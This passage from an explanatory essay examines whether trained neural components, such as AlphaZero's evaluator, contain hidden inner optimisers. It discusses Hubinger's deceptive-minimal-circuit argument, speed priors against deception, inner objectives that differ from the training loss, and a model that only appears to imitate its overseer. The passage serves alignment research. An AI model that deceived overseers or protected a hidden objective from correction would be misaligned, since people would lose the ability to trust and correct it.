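Even the narrower claim is hard to prove. A proof would naturally give a recipe for turning any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller one, but the circuit might be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient recipe could find the part to remove. The proof would also have to exclude tasks that have an optimiser built into them, since a circuit that predicts a skilled opponent's moves may need to reproduce the opponent's search. This exclusion could well apply to AlphaZero's value network, which has to predict the results of games between players that search.

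Hubinger answered Christiano in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) with a counterexample that depends on two assumptions. The first is that, for some family of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning. For example, it might receive labelled images, find a model that fits them, and use that model to classify a new image. The second is that for at least one of these tasks the model it finds is deceptive. Hubinger combines the family into a single task that begins by picking one of the originals at random. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average across the family, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and on some inputs it will run a deceptive model. The argument relies on the fact that the quickest way to find a model may not find the one that runs fastest.

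One reader observed that the proof doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit learns. It would work for any property that a circuit might have. It establishes that the question about families of tasks and the question about single tasks have the same answer, but it does not establish what that answer is.

Another reader doubted that the smallest or fastest circuit would need to learn. People use machine learning because they cannot write down the solution to a problem such as image recognition. A circuit that already contained the solution would not need to search for it. Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers grows with the number of tasks, so with enough tasks, a learning algorithm must be smaller.

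A table with an answer for every possible 20-bit input needs about a million entries, but twenty layers of switches are enough to find the right one. Stored answers are therefore a much stronger alternative to search when the measure is depth rather than size.

Later work mostly considers whether a penalty on computation could prevent deception, a narrower aim than preventing hidden search. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese distinguishes a limit on the maximum computation per input from a penalty on the average. A maximum leaves spare computation on easy inputs, whereas a penalty on the average discourages every unnecessary step. One way to penalise the average is to attach extra output layers partway through a network and reward it for answering early. However, the fastest program that does well in training may resemble a lookup table and fail on new inputs.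 *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) is more optimistic, and suggests that a well-tuned penalty would largely stop training from favouring deceptive optimisers for their simple objectives. It does not consider optimisers that arise during training and then act to protect their objectives from change.

According to *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, the main obstacle is that a penalty on the outer program does not carry over to the programs it finds by searching. Hubinger's counterexample exploits this gap. One proposed solution is to let each gate send its output to only one other gate. An oversized part would then make the whole circuit oversized, so the smallest circuit would consist of the smallest parts. But such circuits have to recompute a result every time they need it, which makes them too limited for interesting problems, according to the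 review. This work neither proves nor refutes the 2019 conjecture.

### What the view has to assume

The case against a hidden search is strongest for a component with a narrow target, separate training and little computation to spare. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by restricting what each system learns to do, and by building many specialised services instead of one general system. They also suspect that a network that learns to model people, who often optimise, could reuse that machinery to do its own optimising. The warehouse judge outputs only a single number, but both concerns apply to it because it is a language model already trained on human writing about a wide range of subjects.

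Separate training matters because training pushes a world model or evaluator towards accuracy only if its loss measures accuracy. If a world model is also adjusted according to how well the planner does, training will favour predictions that lead to successful plans, whether or not they are true. A participant in a discussion of LeCun's architecture remarked that the design rests on an undefended assumption that the world model and actor will stay distinct through training. AlphaZero's planner and evaluator are not trained separately, because they share layers.

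The amount of spare computation depends on memory as well as the number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them, since this gives them longer to compute. Colognese describes a simple way to give a network a scratchpad, by feeding its output back in as part of its next input. A judge that writes notes about a schedule before scoring it has this kind of memory, and each further run gives it more time to compare alternatives.

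## The case that training pushes every component to optimise

In the comments on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, one participant asked why training would create another optimiser inside a system that already was an optimiser. Another replied that training pushes each module to optimise something because that makes the module better at its own job.

The one-sentence reply leaves its reasoning implicit. Gradient descent changes a module in whatever way lowers the loss. If a world model predicts better after comparing several interpretations of a scene, or an evaluator is more accurate after checking a few replies, its loss falls, even if a search program elsewhere does similar work. Byrnes doubts that AlphaZero's network searches, but he accepted that learning to predict search-guided games makes the network more likely to do so. The post on LeCun's architecture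 adds that if programmers train all the modules together, the world model could start to learn an implicit policy, as could the configurator, which adjusts the other modules.

Some tasks can't be done well without search. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, one participant described a game that starts from a random string of text. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a hash function scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the last string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Random play wins half the time, while a player who can try all 1,024 sequences of moves will almost certainly find a winning one. Rules of thumb don't help, because the hash leaves no patterns to learn. A critic who had argued that rules of thumb could reach any level of performance conceded the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define them.

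Training pushes each module towards accuracy, and search is only one way to achieve it. Chess has many regularities, so a network can also become more accurate by storing better patterns. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose network absorbed the results of its own searches.

In one sense, the claim about modules is true but uninformative. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes learning systems as levels of optimisation problems, each with its own objective, data and parameters, and each solved by gradient descent. Under a description that broad, optimisation is almost everywhere, so we can't use it to determine whether an evaluator compares moves before it scores a position.

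### A world model with an optimiser inside

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument to the world model, the component where an optimiser seems least likely. Suppose programmers train a network to predict the rest of a surveillance video from its first part. They want only a model of the scene. But training can score only the predicted footage, not the world model itself, so any network that predicts the footage accurately will score well.

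Ruthenis expects training to begin with shallow rules that link surface features of the video to the prediction, since those lower the loss soonest. An optimiser might come later, because a detailed model of the scene needs a long description, whereas a general problem-solver that works out the scene as it runs could be much simpler. There would also be many such problem-solvers, with various goals, but only about one world model that fits. A bias towards simple solutions would therefore favour the optimiser, but a bias towards fast ones would oppose it, because deriving a model and then running it takes longer than just running it (unless the optimiser finds a faster model than training could).

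Ruthenis saw gaps in this argument. Gradient descent has to build the problem-solver gradually from the early rules, which may never become general enough. The problem-solver also has only one video to work with at a time, whereas training uses all of them. Ruthenis thought these two difficulties might partly offset each other, because by the time an optimiser appeared, the network would already contain much of a world model for it to use.

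Another participant asked where the optimiser would be if the world model were a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with a handwritten procedure for answering questions. Ruthenis had not assumed that design, and the argument seems to apply mainly to modules whose structure programmers do not specify.

The comparison of simplicity is weaker than it looks. Critics of such arguments point out that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than drawing programs at random from all those that fit the data. One reply is that training starts from random parameters, so it will tend to find simple behaviours if more parameter settings produce them. That may well be true, but it does not show that a search is the simplest way for a fixed network to produce the behaviour.

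### How much search training should favour

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to make the case for inner search. They measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of possible policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning rules of thumb, or it can produce a network that does some of the selection at run time.

Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. For the warehouse judge, these might be *N* depots whose good schedules have nothing in common. Training has *P* bits to spend. Building a search that contributes *x* bits costs *f*(*x*), and training divides what remains among all the depots. The search can put all of its *x* bits into whichever depot comes up. The best amount of search is then

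$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If *f* gets steeper as *x* grows and *P* is large enough, the maximum is where $f'(x^*) = N$. At that point, one more bit of search would require *N* bits of training, which could instead give every depot one more bit of tuning.

As an illustration, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 1,000, then *x*\* is 5 with 10 depots. The search takes 25 bits to build, and each depot gets 97.5 bits of tuning. With 40 depots, *x*\* is 20. The search takes 400 bits and each depot gets 15 bits of tuning, so search contributes more than half of the optimisation. Beyond about 63 depots, training puts all 1,000 bits into search, and *x* stays at its maximum of 31.6.

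Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Evolution had to spread its tuning over a very wide range of conditions, so the fixed policies it gave plants are simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimising themselves, using what they perceive at the time.

The model assumes that building a search takes the same effort whatever the value of *N*, because a search algorithm looks much the same in every environment. A reader of the online version objected that practical searches rely on knowledge of the problem. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops but hard in general, so a search that exploits the easy case has to be built for it. A co-author agreed that the effort would vary, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimisation they need. The reader had the opposite intuition.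 Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is also hard to count. For example, forty depots could count as forty different problems or as one problem with forty street maps.

### Adding a built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues discuss built-in search separately and leave it out of the formula. The extension that follows is not theirs. Suppose a written search program contributes a further *s* bits in every situation:

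$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + s$$

Since *s* does not depend on *x*, it does not affect where the maximum is, and the condition is still $f'(x^*) = N$. With 40 depots, *x*\* remains 20, however powerful the written search is.

Built-in search lowers *x*\* only if it duplicates the inner search. Let *r* be the share of the inner search's work that the written search would have done anyway. The inner search then adds only (1 − *r*)*x* bits, and the condition becomes

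$$f'(x^*) = (1 - r)N$$

If 80% of the inner work is redundant, *x*\* for 40 depots falls from 20 to 4. Bringing it back to 20 would take 200 depots.

The two views therefore differ on *r*. Someone who expects no hidden search in AlphaZero's network assumes that *r* is close to 1, while someone who makes the reply about modules' own jobs assumes that it is close to 0. How high *r* is depends largely on where training measures the loss. TreeQN's loss comes after the built-in search, so *r* could be high. AlphaZero's loss applies to the network's own outputs, so *r* for the value output is about 0 during training.

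A strong built-in search could still matter in a way the formula doesn't capture. If training scores the whole system and the system already plays nearly perfectly, the best *x* may be unchanged, but reaching it will barely improve the score, so gradient descent would push only weakly towards it.

### Diversity, compression and size

Experiments on in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input, partially test the role of *N*. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. A network can predict the next ball by working out which training urn the sequence probably came from, or by counting the balls so far and estimating the mixture from those counts alone. Networks trained on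 few urns behaved as if they used the stored urns, while networks trained for equally long on more urns behaved as if they were counting. The same happened in a regression task and a classification task. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) similarly reports that test loss rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

Longer training had the opposite effect. With a moderate number of urns, networks that had learned to count went back to stored answers as training continued. The model of Hubinger and colleagues has a similar tendency. If *P* rises from 1,000 to 5,000 with 40 depots, the search still supplies 20 bits, but tuning rises from 15 to 115 bits per depot.

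Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. With *t* for the number of training steps and *D* for the number of tasks, the log-odds in favour of stored answers are

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the training loss is with stored answers, and the last term measures how much more complex they are. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network counts. As *t* grows, the lower loss matters more and the network switches to stored answers. With many tasks the switch takes much longer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that above a critical diversity it never happens. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards stored answers even at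 high diversity, though their formula allows the delay to become practically infinite.

Counting balls is not a search because it compares no options. These experiments support the claim that diverse tasks favour working things out at run time, but they don't show whether a network would do so by searching.

The complexity term corresponds to another condition in the 2019 paper, compression. Hubinger and colleagues regard a mesa-optimiser as a compressed policy, because training needs to encode only how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. Compression helps most when situations differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do, and doesn't help a network that has to classify random noise.

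They also expect larger networks to be more likely to contain mesa-optimisers, since a larger network can represent more algorithms. In the urn experiments, however, wider networks relied more on stored answers, and the fitted penalty on complexity shrank as width grew. A wide network can store the long list of answers that a narrow one would have to compress.

Extra layers may work differently, because they allow more steps in sequence. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied transformers that look for a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. They proved that for every *k* ≥ 3 there is a *k*-layer transformer that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, so three layers give a horizon of 2 steps and eight layers give 33. The horizon grows this fast because each additional layer joins stretches of path that earlier layers have found. This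 weakens the objection that a network without loops needs a separate layer for each step of a search. But the transformer receives the whole graph as input, while a chess network would have to generate the positions it examines.

### Can gradient descent get there?

A network may be able to implement a search that training never produces, because gradient descent can reach it only if nearly every step on the way is an improvement. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability.

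*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a direct test in which researchers gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path. In simple random graphs the goal was usually a step or two away, and networks trained on these did badly when they had to search further. The researchers then built training graphs in which shortcuts did not work and long searches were as common as short ones. A six-layer network learned to solve these almost perfectly. For each point, the network kept a record of which other points could be reached from it, and it merged these records from layer to layer.

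As the graphs grew, the chance that an eight-layer network learned the task at all fell almost to zero. In a separate test with graphs of 31 points, adding parameters brought no consistent improvement. The networks were tiny, and the paper doesn't rule out that much larger ones or other training methods would do better. But the results are evidence against the idea that training will produce search wherever search would help. Ordinary data usually contain shortcuts, and when a shortcut lowers the loss, training pushes the network less towards learning anything else.

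In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified transformer will learn depth-first search without any examples of a search to copy. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, backs up and tries the next. The agent explores a hidden tree of branching choices one step at a time and gets a reward only when it finds the goal. On trees one level deep, it learns to avoid repeating a choice and to back out of dead ends. On trees two levels deep, it then learns to leave a whole branch once it has tried everything there. The learned search also works on deeper trees. Each stage earns reward by itself, so gradient descent can build the algorithm one part at a time. However, the researchers chose the order of the trees, and ordinary training may not provide such convenient stages.

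That agent searches over many forward passes, and each new input includes its earlier moves. Recurrence, which carries information from one run to the next, gives a network more time to compute, but it does not remove the problem of reachability. In the 2024 experiments, three layers were enough for transformers to search step by step on every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew.

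### Search for the intended thing

The formula for *x*\* measures how many bits a search contributes, but not what the search is for. It also assumes that the network can identify its options, predict where they lead and judge the results well enough for search to help. A network that did all this could still be searching for exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a value network could compare the opponent's replies by the chance of winning.

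An argument that training favours search is therefore only part of an argument for danger. The other part, which the maze with red doors illustrated, is that the inner objective has to agree with the loss only on the training data, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts it. Even data that reveal the right objective may not ensure that the agent learns it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward when a lamp is on, in a room where pressing a button always lights the lamp ten seconds later. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that maximises button presses behaves just like one that maximises light, and training selects by behaviour, so it could produce either.

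## What a planner and an evaluator learn when each is defined by the other

An evaluator in reinforcement learning usually estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. That reward depends on what the system does next, and therefore on the planner. The planner learns to prefer actions that the evaluator scores highly. Each component supplies part of the other's training target, so both targets change during training. In simple cases, mathematical results older than deep learning establish exactly which functions the two components approach, but not how a network computes them.

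### The Bellman equation and policy iteration

Suppose a system in state *s* takes action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under π is the total reward the system can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

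$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*′ with reward *r*. The equation defines the evaluator's ideal output for a given planner.

A lorry can wait at its depot, which earns 1 a day, or drive to a busier depot, which earns nothing that day and 2 on every later day. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the policy is always to wait, the first depot is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. The busier depot is worth 20.

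The planner can now improve by choosing, in each state, the action that looks best according to these values. This is called acting greedily:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Waiting today scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and driving scores 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new policy is to drive. That raises the value of the first depot to 18. When the planner compares the actions again, waiting scores 17.2 and driving still scores 18, so the policy stays the same. The evaluator now gives the correct values for the planner's policy, and the planner is greedy with respect to those values. This pair is a fixed point, and the process of alternating between the two updates to reach it is called policy iteration.

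The method doesn't go round in circles because the Bellman equation is a contraction. If we put two different guesses for *V* into its right-hand side, the rewards are the same in both and cancel, and what remains of the difference shrinks by the factor γ. Two guesses that differ by at most 100 in any state differ by at most 90 after one update and by less than 1 after 44. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same solution. The same holds for the Bellman optimality equation, which puts a maximum over actions where the first equation has an average over π. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for policy iteration:

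$$\|Q_k - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^k \, \|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* first, and *Q*\* is that value under the best policy. *k* counts the rounds, and the double bars mean the largest error over all states and actions.

This guarantee assumes a table with a separate entry for every state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so correcting one value also changes others. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement learning has no general guarantee of convergence outside the tabular case, and that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any warning.

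### AlphaZero's loss

AlphaZero's training is an approximate form of policy iteration. Silver and colleagues fit both outputs of the network with a single loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term compares the value output *v* with the result of the game, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second compares the policy output **p** with **π**, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The last term penalises large parameters.

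Suppose the search spends its 800 simulations on three moves, which get 600, 150 and 50 visits. The targets for the policy output are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. If the network gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second term is 0.85. It would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network matched the visit shares exactly. If the value output is 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the first term adds 0.64.

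The tree search does the job of the greedy step. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves on the policy output because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest estimated values. Because the search looks many moves ahead, rather than one like the classical greedy step, a single round can improve the policy by much more.

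AlphaZero's value output learns from games between players that search, but a value network can also learn from players that don't. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a similar method for the board game Hex, in which a network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a tree search, the "expert", and then guides the next search. Generating the more than 100,000 expert games that a value network would need was impractical, so the value network learned from games between apprentices, which did not use a tree search. The argument that an evaluator needs to look ahead because it predicts searching players therefore applies to AlphaZero but not to this system.

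If AlphaZero's training reached a fixed point, its policy and value outputs would agree about which moves are good. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that they contradict each other in many states, and that the value output can generalise poorly even where the program plays optimally. We therefore can't assume the network has learned the functions that exact policy iteration would produce.

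The tree search can make up for much of this during play. Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, interprets looking ahead with a trained evaluator as one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. One step removes most of the error if the starting point is good enough, and looking further ahead improves the starting point. This helps explain how a rough evaluator can support very strong play. It also means strong play by the whole program is weak evidence about what the evaluator computes.

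### What anchors the loop

If a planner and an evaluator only had to agree with each other, they could agree on anything. In the lorry example, the daily earnings prevent this. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game prevent it by determining the score of finished games, both in training and within the tree search.

Suppose that programmers instead trained a chess evaluator only to agree with a search over its own scores, and let it score finished games as well. An evaluator that gave White 0.3 in every position would have no error, because a search that finds only scores of 0.3 returns 0.3. An evaluator for the reverse game, in which the player who is checkmated wins, would also have no error. A finished game has no next position, so this training doesn't constrain its score. Each way of scoring finished games therefore gives a different consistent evaluator, and a planner that was greedy for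 it would play that version of chess expertly. The pair would then have an objective that nobody wrote, whether or not either component ran a search.

Discounting removes this freedom, but it doesn't give the planner a goal. If γ is below 1 and there are no rewards, the only bounded solution is a value of 0 everywhere, so the planner has no basis for preferring one action to another.

An anchor doesn't always leave a single solution either. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies systems whose state varies continuously, such as the position of a robot arm. For linear systems with quadratic costs, it proves under standard conditions that the Bellman equation has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, where *n* is the number of dimensions of the state. There are at least 2 solutions for one dimension, 70 for four and 184,756 for ten, but only one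 produces a stable system.

In the simplest case, *x* is a position on a line, the planner chooses the velocity *u*, and the running cost is *x*² + *u*². In continuous time and without discounting, a total cost of *Px*² satisfies the Bellman equation if *P*² = 1, and the greedy velocity is −*Px*. With *P* = 1, the planner moves towards 0 and stops there. With *P* = −1, it moves away from 0 ever faster, while the evaluator gives a total cost of −*x*², which must be wrong because the running cost is never negative. But the error in the Bellman equation is zero for both solutions, so training that only reduces this error can't distinguish them. You et al. found that common training methods do converge to unstable solutions, and proposed a network that can only represent positive costs.

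### Ten moves of search from five rounds of training

The loop can also give an evaluator a target that reflects a much deeper search than the program ever runs. The following calculation illustrates this but does not come from the literature.

Take a one-player puzzle with three possible moves in every position, and an initial evaluator $V_0$. In each round, a written search looks *d* moves ahead from every position, scores the positions it reaches with the previous evaluator, and returns the highest score. Training then fits the new evaluator to these results exactly. If $S_d$ stands for a search *d* moves deep, then

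$$V_k = S_d V_{k-1} = S_{kd} V_0$$

because the best of the best scores is simply the best score overall. With *d* = 2 and *k* = 5, each search examines 3² = 9 final positions. Yet the fifth evaluator gives the same score as a search ten moves deep, which would examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Real training never fits a target exactly. If each round adds an error of at most 0.02, the fifth evaluator can differ from the full ten-move search by up to 0.1. The example fits AlphaZero's policy output better than its value output, because each round's visit counts reflect moves the network learned to favour from earlier searches.

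A network could match $V_5$ in several ways. It could store patterns that give the right score for every position. It could search ten moves ahead within its layers, although this would involve 59,049 positions, far too many for most networks to handle in a single forward pass. Or it could store patterns equivalent to $V_4$ and look two moves ahead, evaluating only nine positions. These networks would all have the same outputs and the same loss.

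The mixture shows why many rounds of training need not produce a deep inner search. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't add two moves of inner search every round. It can keep doing a small search over stored judgements that improve each round, or not search at all. Finding out how far ahead chess networks look requires experiments on their internal activations.

Knowing that a component learned from a search-based target tells us little about how the component itself works. Silver and colleagues describe Meep, an older chess program whose training adjusted its evaluator at every position in a conventional search tree. Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, but its evaluator could not search, because it was a weighted sum of features that programmers had designed.

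The second is the Hex system. After training on moves from a search that ran 10,000 simulations, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against that search, matching its strength with one forward pass per move. However, it had not reproduced the search move for move. In an earlier test, with a quarter of the final training data, its first choice differed from the search's about 48% of the time. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the old one in 97% of games. The old search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version. The network had learned something useful about Hex, but these results don't show whether it had stored patterns or looked ahead.

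### Reading values out of a planner

A planner can contain information about values even if no part of the system outputs a score. Developers often train a planner to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference policy, here $\hat\pi$. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, multiplied by a constant β. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, give the general form of the solution:

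$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

*A*(*s*, *a*) is the advantage of an action, meaning its value minus the average value of acting from that state. For two actions *a* and *b*, we can turn the formula round to get the difference in their values:

$$A(s,a) - A(s,b) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} - \log \frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(b \mid s)} \right]$$

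Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives both actions the same probability, and the trained planner gives them 0.731 and 0.269. The logarithm of 0.731/0.269 is about 1, so the first action is worth about 1 more than the second. If the reference policy had given the first action 0.9 and the second 0.1, the same trained probabilities would imply that the first action is worth about 1.2 less than the second. The planner would still choose the first action more often, but training would have lowered its probability from 0.9 to 0.731.

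The same idea applies approximately to AlphaZero. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search's visit shares approximate the solution to a similar problem, with a penalty for departing from the network's own policy output. A policy output trained on visit shares therefore also learns about differences in value between moves. It does not learn the overall level of value, because a won position and a lost one give the same probabilities if those differences are the same.

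Reading an objective out of a planner in this way does not prove that the planner searches. A table containing only the numbers 0.731 and 0.269 encodes the same difference. The calculation gives an answer for any two policies that assign every action a nonzero probability, including two chosen at random. The implied values are then much like the behavioural objective of a bottle cap, which an observer can always write down. A stricter test would check whether the values are consistent from one state to the next, as the Bellman equation requires. A planner that failed this test would probably not be following one consistent objective, but a planner that relied on well-trained habits, without searching, could still pass.

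### A loop anchored in human judgement

For many tasks, such as setting economic policy, no set of rules can score the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training loop that uses human judgement instead. A person *H* answers a question by breaking it into subquestions, giving these to several copies of a model *X*, and combining their answers. Together, *H* and the copies form a system called Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). The model then learns to give this system's answer by itself, and the next round uses copies of the improved model.

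At first the copies of *X* are useless, and *X* learns to answer only the questions that *H* can answer alone. *H* can then use *X* to answer slightly harder ones. For example, once *X* can follow a chain of 32 steps, *H* can follow one of 64 by asking one copy for the first 32 steps and another for the rest. Starting from a single step, *X* reaches 64 after six doublings, even though no training answer needs more than two subquestions.

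The researchers tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of one-way links. A simple program took the place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The experiments don't show whether people can break down difficult real-world questions in the same way.

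A fixed point of this loop is a model that gives the same answers as *H* working with copies of that model. *H* anchors the loop, because if *H* always passed on the first copy's answer unchanged, every model would be a fixed point, just as every constant score was for the unanchored chess evaluator. Christiano and colleagues stress that the objective is only implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. If the method works, the model learns an objective that nobody wrote down, as the designers intended.

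The finished model doesn't have to break questions down internally, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. Hubinger was more worried about what it might do instead. He argued in an online discussion that a model which merely appears to imitate a trusted person is probably a mesa-optimiser whose objective happens to produce similar behaviour. Another participant objected that even a perfect imitation inherits whatever is dangerous in the process it copies. Hubinger agreed, and concluded that developers should choose a process that would not deceive anyone and make sure the model is really trying to imitate it.

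*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of the method that addresses the second part. Whenever the training target changes, the person and the copies also examine the model itself. This checks how the model works, which matching its answers cannot do.

### When is a value function aligned?

Demski and Byrnes discussed what it means for an evaluator to have the right objective. Byrnes had written that a system's value function might differ from its reward function, and treated this as a possible alignment problem. Demski replied that the two should differ. If the reward is for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because someone there will soon be at the bottom. Demski thinks alignment between the two already has a precise definition, which is that the value function solves the Bellman equation for the reward function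 and the system's world model.

Byrnes accepted the correction and explained the confusion. He had been thinking of a planner that imagines a course of events, such as a trip to buy sweets, and an evaluator that judges the imagined outcome. Such an evaluator has to predict the rewards along the way. After many trips, though, a person may put on their shoes out of habit, because that step has itself acquired a high value. Byrnes thought brains use both explicit planning and learned habits, and that most of the danger lies in the planning. Demski's definition covers both cases, provided the evaluator's target is the expected sum of rewards.

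Real evaluators only approximate the solution, so Demski added the condition that their predictions be reliably good, with almost no chance of a catastrophic mistake, rather than merely good on average. Ordinary training does not ensure this. If an evaluator is wrong by 1 in one of a million positions and exactly right in the rest, its mean squared error is only one in a million, yet a planner that looks for high scores may well choose that position. The contraction bound concerns the largest error at any position, not the average error.

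Byrnes doubted that closeness to the right value function was the best way to think about safety. He imagined a system that did nothing unless it found an action with a positive value. Its evaluator was strange in most respects but gave every catastrophic action a negative value. The evaluator would be badly misaligned by Demski's first definition, but it could still be safe.

The result of You and colleagues shows that the cost function −*x*² solves the Bellman equation perfectly but leads to disastrous behaviour, so in continuous systems the definition has to specify which solution is meant. The definition also takes the reward function as given, whether or not it reflects what people want. Its main limitation for the question of hidden optimisers is that it concerns only the evaluator's outputs, so an evaluator could meet it either by searching or by storing every answer.

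### Tiny Recursive Models

Recent models called Tiny Recursive Models contain a loop of this kind inside a single small system. They solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly revising two internal records, the current answer and a scratchpad. The same small network first updates the scratchpad using the puzzle and the current answer, then updates the answer using the scratchpad. In the standard version, training compares the answer with the correct solution, so it needs no separate evaluator.

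Asadulaev and colleagues interpret each update as a planner's improvement step. They compare the probabilities the model would give before and after an update, and treat the logarithm of their ratio as a kind of advantage score. If an update raises the probability of a digit from 0.2 to 0.4, that digit's score is log 2, or about 0.69. Relying more on the update improves the prediction if the correct digit's score exceeds the average score of all digits, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

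This led to a new training method in which each update has its own target, a partly corrupted version of the solution, with less corruption at each step. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, a model trained this way scored 40.0% with 18 updates, while the original design scored 40.4% with 336. Most of the original's updates therefore seem to have been unnecessary to reach that level. On Sudoku, the new method reached a similar final score but learned more slowly.

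The interpretation describes how an update changes the output. It doesn't show that the network compares candidate answers, because the logarithm of the ratio can be calculated for any two sets of probabilities, however the network produced them. Asadulaev and colleagues also say they did not aim to interpret the model's internal states.

A second system has an explicit evaluator. Behzadian, Daley and colleagues, in *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a model to edit Sudoku grids with no solved examples, using only scores from a program that checks the rules. That program is the anchor. Before each edit, the evaluator updates its scratchpad *n* times and then estimates the value of the grid. The error in this estimate has two parts:

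$$\|U_n - V^\pi\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^K} \;+\; L_V\,\frac{L_z^{\,n}}{1-L_z}\,C_z$$

$U_n$ is the estimate after *n* updates, and ε measures how far the estimate would be from satisfying the Bellman equation after unlimited updates. *K* is the number of edits covered by each training target. $L_z$ is the factor by which an update brings two scratchpads closer together, $C_z$ is an upper bound on the size of the first update, and $L_V$ measures how sensitive the estimate is to the scratchpad.

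If $L_z$ is 0.9, sixteen updates reduce the second part to about a fifth of its initial size, but the first part stays the same however long the evaluator runs. The scratchpad can therefore settle completely at its own fixed point while the value it produces is still far from the Bellman equation's fixed point.

In one experiment, Behzadian and colleagues trained evaluators with two updates and then ran them with sixteen. Forcing the updates to be a contraction cut the drift in the value estimates from 0.156 to 0.038. The share of easy 4×4 puzzles solved also fell, from 93.3% to 90.7%, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The model solved only 4% of full 9×9 puzzles, but three standard reinforcement learning methods with the same underlying network solved none.

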